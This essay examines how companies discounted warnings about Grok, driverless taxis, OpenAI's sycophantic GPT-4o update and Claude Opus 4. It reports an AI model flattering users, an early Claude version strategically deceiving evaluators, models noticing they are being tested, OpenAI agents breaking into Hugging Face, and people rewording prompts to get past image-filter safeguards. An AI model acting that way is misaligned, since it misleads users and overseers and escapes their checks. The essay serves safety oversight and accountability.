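On 1 January a user complained that the feature was "wildly irresponsible" because it did not properly exclude children. An xAI employee thanked the user and wrote that the team was looking into tighter safeguards. The reply was a reasonable one to give a stranger, and it shows somebody at the company understood the complaint.

The company's official statements focused instead on punishing users. On 3 January Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X's safety account promised to remove illegal material and suspend the users responsible. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) notes that X did not announce any change to Grok. When CNN asked xAI for comment, it received an automated email that said "Legacy Media Lies". The company had set up this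 reply before it knew what any particular journalist would ask, so it was rejecting questions because of who sent them.

The company later restricted the tool, first by limiting image generation to paying users, which critics called charging for abuse. DW reports that on 14 January, X announced measures to stop the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. The Washington Post found that people in the United States could still make them in the separate Grok app.

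Musk said that he knew of no naked underage images from Grok and that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes have unexpected results. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company repeated that the users responsible had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The safeguards were minimal, since people could defeat them by asking for a bikini, though some users surely did work to get around them. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that a company can certainly build a check for children in images, but that it slows the system down and sometimes blocks harmless requests.

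There is limited evidence that xAI discounted these warnings because of their source. Its reply to journalists and Musk's habit of describing demands for safeguards as censorship are consistent with that explanation. But X's own safety staff reportedly had no more success than outsiders, which suggests that managers objected to the content of the warning as much as to the people who gave it. They also had a commercial reason to object, since Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher between 1 and 19 January than in the same part of December.

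### What regulators have done about Grok

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok in January, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) ordered xAI on 16 January to stop creating and distributing the sexual images. Ten days later, the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026) announced a similar demand from a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general. The attorneys general wrote directly to xAI, but only after the harm had occurred. The Illinois Attorney General, who also signed, acknowledged that new restrictions seemed to have reduced the number of images.

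In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). SpaceX estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in papers for its stock market listing. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards.

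Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX on 23 November over Grok's generation of non-consensual sexual images. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports their allegations that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature" and that Grok can still make such images. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The British and European investigations also remain open. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened its case against X on 12 January, narrowed it to illegal content in October, and has made no findings on X's compliance (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). In February, Ofcom decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this case (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

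The European Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examined X's own risk reports. European law requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. X had produced three such reports, none of which assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A regulator would have learned more about Grok from the campaigners' four-page letter than from these reports.

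### Cruise and San Francisco's officials

Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2022 and 2023. The city had to deal with the taxis on its streets, but California issued the permits, so city officials were outsiders to both the company and the permitting decision.

Firefighters complained repeatedly about Cruise's driverless taxis, which stopped in front of fire engines, drove into emergency scenes and ran over hoses. By August 2023 the fire department had recorded 55 cases that year of driverless cars getting in its crews' way, including cars run by Cruise's competitor Waymo. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said that the cars were "not ready for prime time". Cruise replied that it had driven millions of miles without a death or life-threatening injury. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, later complained that people were sensationalising anything the cars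 did differently from human drivers.

On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at all hours. The commissioners had heard the fire department's complaints three days earlier. John Reynolds, who voted in favour, had been a lawyer at Cruise. A week later a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet.

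On the night of 2 October, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

City officials had not warned of this accident. They had mostly complained about cars that stopped and would not move, but this car did its worst damage by moving after it had stopped. It was pulling over to clear the road, which is roughly what the fire department wanted stalled cars to do. Cruise could have fixed every problem on the department's list and still had this accident.

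The complaints were relevant at a more general level, because they showed that the cars often failed to recognise an unusual situation and carried on with an ordinary manoeuvre. An engineer who took that seriously might have asked what else the software would misread. But a warning this broad covers thousands of possible accidents, and its connection to this one is easier to see afterwards.

The city had also asked for fuller reporting of incidents, and Cruise's response to the crash supported that request. The company's first accounts focused on the human driver who had caused the crash. Its staff tried to show regulators a video of the whole event, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits on 24 October.

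Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In its 2024 report to the boards of Cruise and General Motors, the firm found no proof that Cruise's leaders had intended to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" mentality towards regulators, among other failings. This is direct evidence of the attitude the experiments describe, but the firm was explaining how Cruise behaved after the accident. It did not establish that the same attitude had made engineers ignore the fire department before the accident.

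### Waymo and the Austin school buses

Even a company that responds politely to an outsider's complaint may not solve the problem. In the autumn of 2025, the Austin Independent School District in Texas found that Waymo's driverless taxis were illegally passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Bus cameras had recorded the violations. Like San Francisco, Austin had little say, because Texas does not let its cities regulate driverless cars.

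By 20 November the district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, including some that happened after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo refused, but in December it recalled the software on more than 3,000 vehicles. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, but accepted that the cars should behave better around buses.

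The district brought out buses so that Waymo could record their lights and stop signs, as Wired describes in *A School District Tried to Help Train Waymos to Stop for School Buses* (2026). The violations continued in January, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an inquiry.

Waymo accepted the district's facts, worked with the people who had complained and changed its software. It did not dismiss the district as ignorant or hostile. It rejected only the district's proposed pause. That may have been defensible in November, if Waymo's engineers had good reason to expect the next update to work and thought that human drivers would replace the taxis and cause more crashes. The case for the pause grew stronger after each failed update. The district's police noted that almost no human drivers ticketed for passing a bus got a second ticket.

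No child was hurt in the violations that the district reported, but Cruise could have said much the same about fire engines in the summer of 2023. Waymo can therefore learn more about the danger from the number of violations than from the absence of injuries.

### How much weight a critic deserves

Critics do exaggerate, and many have interests of their own. San Francisco's officials wanted more control over their streets. In August 2023 the fire department wrote in its records that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance with a patient who later died, but Cruise said its video showed that the ambulance had room to pass. Some of the groups that wrote about Grok campaign against technology companies, and one, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, campaigns against pornography in general. It would probably have objected to a spicy mode however carefully xAI had built it.

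When a group objects to most products, whether safe or dangerous, the mere fact that it has complained is weak evidence of danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that a group objects to 95% of dangerous products and 80% of safe ones. Its objection multiplies the odds of danger by 95/80, or about 1.2. If another group objects to 50% of dangerous products but only 5% of safe ones, its objection multiplies the odds by 10. A company that gives the second group much more weight is being fair.

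The groups that wrote about Grok described a specific limit in the product and what would happen if xAI removed it. Anyone at xAI could have tested this in an afternoon, and after that the groups' motives would hardly have mattered. The Austin school district had video of a taxi passing a school bus, and any bias on the district's part wouldn't make the video less accurate. A biased critic may still choose which facts to report, so a company should also look for what the critic has left out.

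If an interest in the outcome is a reason to discount a critic, it is also a reason to discount a product manager who says the critic is wrong. Cruise had more to gain from the August vote than the fire department had to lose, and xAI gained users while it was deciding how to respond.

A company could list a complaint's claims without the sender's name and ask engineers what evidence would settle each one. It would consider the name only when deciding which claims to check first, or how much to believe a claim that nobody can check. Removing the name would not always hide the sender, since everyone at Waymo would know who had sent a complaint about Austin's school buses. It would also remove useful information if the sender were an expert. A simpler test is for recipients to ask whether they would investigate if a respected colleague had sent the same evidence. If so, they should investigate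 the outsider's complaint too.

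## Testers' doubts set against usage figures and release dates

A company chooses its own testers and asks them to find faults, so it has less reason to distrust them than to distrust a stranger. But it can still release a product against their judgement. Before a launch, it has to weigh their doubts against test scores, usage figures and whatever it would lose by waiting.

### What a release decision weighs

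OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed updates to ChatGPT that spring. Engineers ran each new version through automatic tests of its maths, coding, conversation and personality. They also tested its safety, mostly by checking whether it would help someone who wanted to do harm. Red teams attacked a version only if it was among the company's most advanced models or introduced a risky new feature. Experienced staff talked to each version at length, which OpenAI called a "vibe check". The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of users of the old one.

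OpenAI gave these checks different weight. A version that failed the misuse tests could not launch. OpenAI also measured how often its models made things up or deceived people, but mainly to track progress, and a bad vibe check had no fixed consequence.

A manager will find an A/B result easier to defend than a vibe check. In an invented example, 10,000 users compare answers from two versions and 53% prefer the new one. The margin of error is about one percentage point, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance, and anyone can check the arithmetic. The testers may be ten people who can say only that something feels wrong. If the launch goes badly, a manager who followed the figures can point to them, but one who delayed a popular update because of a feeling may never be able to show that the delay prevented anything.

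The margin of error covers only chance differences in who took part. If users like an answer for a bad reason, asking more of them will measure that mistake more precisely but won't correct it.

### How an A/B test can reward a fault

A/B tests can miss the harm flattery does, because users enjoy it immediately and the harm comes later. A man whose chatbot calls his business plan brilliant may press the thumbs-up button and come back the next day, so he is counted as a satisfied user. If he loses his savings a year later, the test will have ended long before and its results won't include the loss.

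Picking the winner from several versions makes this worse. Suppose usefulness and flattery vary independently across versions, follow bell curves of equal width, and are rewarded equally by users. On average, half of the winner's lead will then come from flattery. The winner among five versions will be about 0.8 standard deviations more flattering than a typical version, and the winner among 20 about 1.3. Testing more versions will therefore make the chosen model more flattering as well as more useful.

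A good A/B result can even be a reason to suspect sycophancy. Suppose that 5% of updates are seriously sycophantic, and that 90% of those win their A/B tests, compared with 70% of sound updates. A win then multiplies the odds that an update is sycophantic by 90/70, raising the probability from 5% to about 6%. Suppose also that testers say something feels off about 80% of the sycophantic updates and 20% of the sound ones. Their doubt multiplies the odds by four, raising the probability to about 21%. By the rule for deciding when to investigate a complaint, the company should delay the release if releasing a sycophantic model would do more than about four times as much harm as delaying a sound one.

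These figures are also invented. A real A/B test would give good evidence about other things, such as whether the new version is slow or keeps refusing harmless requests, but it is a poor check on flattery because flattery improves the score.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, oversaw the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2023 OpenAI had hired a firm to measure how often people used the chatbot, which Turley said was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research. By the time of the update, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

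Engineers trained many versions of the model in slightly different ways. In the relevant stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI later concluded that its changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

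The company therefore relied on users' approval twice, first to help train the model and then, in the A/B test, to help show that the training had worked. Because the two sets of evidence were similar, the test added less than it seemed to.

OpenAI put the few versions that scored best for intelligence and safety into A/B tests. A version that staff called HH won. Before releasing it to everyone, the company asked for a vibe check from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A team member told the Times that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep a conversation going, and it validated users in over-the-top language.

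| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Ability, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly help for people who want to do harm | Among the best of the versions |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and return visits | Users liked it and came back more often |
| Vibe check | How the model felt to experienced staff | "Slightly off" |
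| Test for sycophancy | Flattery and agreement | OpenAI had none in its release process |

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it. Neither OpenAI nor the Times mentions a deadline that would have made waiting a problem, and ChatGPT already had a working model.

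The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential".

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring an older version of the model, which took about a day.

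The older version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in science, maths and coding. So even while repairing the mistake, the company again accepted some flattery for the sake of measurable improvements. HH was available for less than a week, so it is unlikely to have caused most of the mental health crises the newspaper found.

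### What the testers told OpenAI

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. In its longer account of 2 May, the company acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but said nobody had explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

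Three employees gave the Times a somewhat different account, in which Model Behavior created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. The accounts could both be true if the team used the word "sycophancy" among themselves and the people who approved the launch heard only that the tone was wrong. In that case, the warning had become vaguer by the time it reached them, and they partly misread it. They still overrode it, because they knew the testers had doubts and chose to rely on the usage figures.

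The testers worked for OpenAI, which had asked for their opinion and evidently heard it, so they were not outsiders in Turner's sense. They were outsiders only in the looser sense that they had no power to stop a launch, and that probably mattered here. If HH had failed a test for helping people make weapons, OpenAI's rules would have blocked its release, however much users liked it.

The managers have a reasonable defense. Testers can be fussy, and their taste may differ from the public's. When OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5 that August, some users said it was cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI has not published how often its testers had found earlier updates slightly off. If they said so every time, their doubt about HH was very weak evidence of a problem, and the invented figure of 20% for how often they doubt sound updates is far too low.

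The better response to a vague doubt is to turn it into a test. Someone could have asked Model Behavior for an example of what felt wrong, written 100 bad business plans, and shown them to both the old version and HH. If the old version had praised ten and HH had praised 30, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. Two people could have done this in about a day, and the managers would then have had a number to weigh against the usage figures. Anthropic had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was working on its own.

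### OpenAI's promise to block launches

In its 2 May account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to stop a launch. It said it would do this based on "qualitative signals, even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and sometimes let volunteers try a new model early.

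Since then, there has been no public example of OpenAI stopping a launch because testers disliked how a model behaved. The closest case is from August 2026, when X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) listed a report that OpenAI had delayed a model, citing a safety review. That same week, the company announced a slowdown after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and nothing public connects the delay with testers' impressions. The lack of public examples is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a company has no reason to announce that it held back an update for a week.

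Other evidence suggests that usage figures remained influential. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" inside OpenAI, telling employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can pursue that goal honestly by making a better product, but HH had also done well on return visits, and anyone who objects to a similar model now has to argue against a stated growth target.

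### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Outside evaluators are freer than employees to give unwelcome advice, but they usually have no more power over the release. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that it deceived people strategically more than any other advanced model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. Apollo did not think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe through deception, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy that version "either internally or externally".

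Anthropic published the advice in May 2025, in the safety report released with the finished model. The company wrote that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had seen, and attributed them mostly, but not entirely, to a fault in the early version, which was far too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. It also noted that most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and that none used a typical instruction to be helpful and honest. Still, it called the increase in deception since its previous model "highly concerning".

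Anthropic did not release the version that Apollo had warned about. It worked on the fault and released a later version that it believed behaved about as well as other models on the market. It based that belief on its own tests of similar situations and admitted that it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model.

This was a weak point in an otherwise good response. Training a model to follow fewer harmful instructions may remove the cause of the deception, or may only stop the deception in the situations the developer tests. Apollo already had tests that had exposed the problem, and running them again would have been the obvious way to find out which had happened. Anthropic also did not address the advice about internal use in its reply.

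In October 2025, five months after Claude Opus 4 was released, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from the model was low. The release was therefore probably defensible, although this evidence came too late to inform the decision.

Anthropic was also unusually open. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had recently been criticised for publishing safety reports late or not at all. If another company had received the same advice and kept it private, outsiders could not have criticised it for failing to repeat the tests. Comparing published warnings will therefore make the more candid companies look worse.

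### METR's review of October 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. One section argued that the models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes in high-stakes work. METR, the non-profit group that also studied the agents in the Hugging Face breach, gave its opinion of that section on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

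METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage. METR put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards or in its attempts to train the models to behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

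This is closer to a warning than a pass, though a busy manager could read it as a pass because METR agreed with the conclusion. If a model is safe because it lacks ability, that reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and METR was saying that Anthropic might not notice when it no longer held.

METR had made a similar criticism in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). The argument relied partly on a small survey of Anthropic's staff, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the release, including its own tests and the lack of any reports that the model had automated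 an important field.

Weeks without a disaster after a model's release are evidence about its safety, but they come too late to inform the decision to release it. For that decision, the company had relied on the kind of argument that METR found inadequate. The review did have some effect, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report.

### Ten working days

Outside evaluators often get little time before a release. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. It ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR did the work unpaid, which makes it less dependent on the company, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before both agreed on the final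 text.

How much an evaluator can learn in ten days depends on how rare the problem is. Suppose METR had completed 300 realistic trials (an invented number) of a model and seen no sabotage. If the model sabotaged one trial in 100, METR would have had a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it sabotaged one in 10,000, the chance would have been only 3%, and evaluators would need about 30,000 trials to reach 95%. At that rate, a company that ran the model a million times a day would have about 100 cases of sabotage daily.

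The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in real use. But a model may notice that it is being tested, and Anthropic staff saw Claude Opus 4 remark on this in its written reasoning.

A longer testing period helps most if evaluators also have money and staff between releases, because they have to write hard tasks before a model arrives. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on a small set of tasks, including 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. To do that by testing alone, METR would have needed more tasks that were hard enough.

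An alternative is to stop tying outside tests to releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' permission. In a June progress report, METR (2026) wrote that regular assessments of a whole company looked much more promising for this kind of risk than checks on one model at its public release. The attack on Hugging Face supports this view, because the agents carried it out during a test inside OpenAI, before any release. Regular assessments also give evaluators more time to think, but they may find a fault in a model months after its release, when withdrawing it would be much harder than delaying it would have been.

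### Who decides what the public may read

A company can also discount an evaluator's warning by controlling which parts of it other people see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This is a fair concern, particularly for anyone who worries about the pace of AI development, but without that evidence readers have to trust METR on much of the assessment.

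Anthropic wrote publicly in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, the company was less certain and called it plausible that it had passed that level, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate for that indicator, but a reader who saw 1.97 would worry more than one who saw only "not yet". In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

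Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November publications, so these details could appear only because the company left them in. METR could disclose any removal and say whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material, so readers could still learn that unpublished evidence existed and mattered. The October review was on worse terms, since Anthropic could have vetoed it altogether. The company ultimately removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

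Outside evaluators' access is improving, at least at Anthropic. The company announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and publish its risk assessments. Six METR staff now have equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though the company can still insist on removing some sensitive findings. Evaluators with this access do not have to wait for a finished model, and they may hear about a problem from the engineer who first noticed it.

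The pseudonymous writer SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few people and too many social ties to Anthropic's staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies. The point about authority is hard to answer because METR, unlike the councils in the plan that followed Aberfan, has no independent arbiter to appeal to. If it objected to a release, it could only publish its objection.

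Publishing an objection can still threaten a company that wants customers and governments to trust it, especially if readers can judge the objection for themselves. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, along with their verdicts. Cotra thinks this would also let other scientists notice if an evaluator was careless or too friendly to the company.

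Companies sometimes delay a release at their own expense. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts the delay of its Mythos model among the costly choices the company has made for safety. A company willing to do this could agree on terms with its evaluators before testing begins. It could set a minimum testing period and promise that evaluators who advise against releasing an early version can run the same tests on the final one. Under the second term, Apollo would have tested the version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic released.

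## Warnings from employees and former employees

An outside evaluator such as Apollo can negotiate terms before testing begins, but an employee who finds a danger while doing her job has no such agreement and works for the people she is warning.

An employee who notices a fault will usually tell her manager first. The manager may fix the problem, pass the concern on or do nothing. If she isn't satisfied, she can drop the matter, go to someone more senior, tell someone outside the company or resign. Once she leaves, she is an outsider even in Turner's narrow sense. She can no longer check whether the company has repaired the fault, and the company can reply that her information is out of date. If she has promised confidentiality, she may have to leave out her best evidence, so the public hears a vaguer warning than her managers did.

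A company can do much more with a specific warning than with a broad one. An engineer can check a claim about one product's output in an afternoon. Checking a claim about how the company runs its tests takes longer and may embarrass senior people. If the claim is that the whole industry is heading for catastrophe, nobody can test it directly in time for the result to be useful.

### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

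Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, did not work on the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, but tested it in his free time. In late 2023 he found what he believed was a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model that Copilot Designer used.

| Date | What Jones did | What Microsoft did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2023 | Reported the flaw to Microsoft | Told him to report it to OpenAI |
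| 14 December 2023 | Posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3 | Told him to delete the letter, which he did |
| 30 January 2024 | Wrote to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington state | Replied that his technique did not get past the filters in its products |
| 6 March 2024 | Wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board | Replied that it had strong internal channels for such concerns, and soon blocked some of the prompts he had used |

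Between the second and third of these dates, sexually explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X and drew tens of millions of views. The technology site 404 Media traced them to a group on the messaging app Telegram whose members recommended Microsoft's image generator and shared ways to reword prompts to get past its filters. Microsoft said it could not reproduce the images and had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its explicit-content filters, but it strengthened its checks on prompts.

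Microsoft's tool was therefore a likely source of at least some of the images. Nobody has shown that the people who made them used the technique Jones had reported. OpenAI, like Microsoft, said that the technique did not defeat its safety systems, and the Telegram group's tricks were simple enough for anyone to discover. Jones fairly called the images an example of the kind of abuse he had worried about. He had warned about the misuse of this model about eight weeks earlier, although he had not predicted this incident.

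His letters in March were easier to check. He told CNBC that "pro-choice" produced pictures of demons and monsters, and that "car accident" could produce sexualised women beside wrecked cars. Anyone at Microsoft could have tested these prompts, since they needed no trick. Within days of CNBC's article, Microsoft blocked "pro choice" and several other phrases, though CNBC found that "car accident" still produced violent images. Blocking a phrase is quick and useful, but the model remains just as likely to produce such images when someone words the request differently.

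Jones also asked Microsoft to change the app's age rating, because Google's app store listed it as suitable for everyone. The company could have done this without any engineering work, even while it disputed the rest of his report.

According to CNBC, Jones said the team received more than 1,000 messages about the product every day and had told him it could investigate only the worst problems. An employee's report, like a customer's, can therefore be held up in triage. Microsoft also treated his December report as a matter for OpenAI, although Microsoft's own customers were using the model. It did have a senior manager pass on his concerns, which is more than most people who find a flaw in a supplier's model can expect.

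### Emails about monitoring at OpenAI

Some months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to a New York Times investigation carried by Business Standard, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

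The Times's reporters saw the messages, but their account of what happened next relies on the two employees, who spoke anonymously. They said OpenAI added no security measures in response. According to 杨's summary of their account, staff had also raised concerns for months about the testing and about the software OpenAI used for everyday security, and each time the company either ignored them or acted very slowly.

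OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, did not directly address the emails in the replies reported in the Chinese account. He said the company has dedicated internal channels for reporting safety concerns. He added that OpenAI had slowed some development work and was changing its plans to make research and testing safer.

The executives' reply shows that they read the emails and weighed them against a release date, so this looks like an overridden warning. But it doesn't show how much danger they saw. An executive might refuse to delay a release for monitoring if she thought it would only produce tidier records, but agree if she expected an agent to attack another company. Without the full emails, outsiders cannot tell what danger the employees described.

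Still, OpenAI could have acted on even a vague version of this warning. It could have listed the tests then running, noted which had automatic monitoring, and estimated how long covering the rest would take. The employees had pointed to a gap that OpenAI closed only after the breach, when it extended monitoring to tests of this kind.

By late September, OpenAI was treating such concerns differently. 杨 reports that the company postponed the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. Employees' objections can evidently delay a release, though by then OpenAI had suffered a public disaster and its executives had much more reason to listen.

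AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on five people familiar with the matter, describes security concerns that staff raised with OpenAI's leaders and board, some of them before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some staff came away from these conversations believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

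The claim was also easy to check, since an administrator can count the people who can open a given file. The complaint stayed the same, but the danger grew because an AI agent can now quickly search a repository whose size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. In October, American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Former employees told Reuters that they were not surprised. Their warnings had mostly concerned access to documents and code, though, and better repository controls would not stop someone from hiding a microphone. The warnings more closely match an allegation in a court filing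 that the engineer used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

In August, before the arrest, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. If so, the company had the staff to do this work and had previously assigned them to other work.

### Warnings about the whole industry

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies know much about the risks of their systems that the public does not, and have little obligation to share it. They said that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because most of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

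A company could not do much about a general warning that AI might cause a catastrophe, but the signatories also made four practical requests. They wanted companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop punishing critics by taking away money they had already earned;
- set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
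- let current and former staff discuss risks in public, provided that they protect trade secrets;
- promise not to retaliate against someone who reveals confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

A lawyer could have met the first request in a week by deleting a clause. The last request is harder for a company to accept, because an employee who is wrong about the risk could still give valuable secrets to a competitor.

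Jacob Coxon gave a broader warning in September 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic after four months as a researcher. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had over 115 million views within days. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that it would later because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". On 5 October he told the New York City Council that AI companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes", according to Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026).

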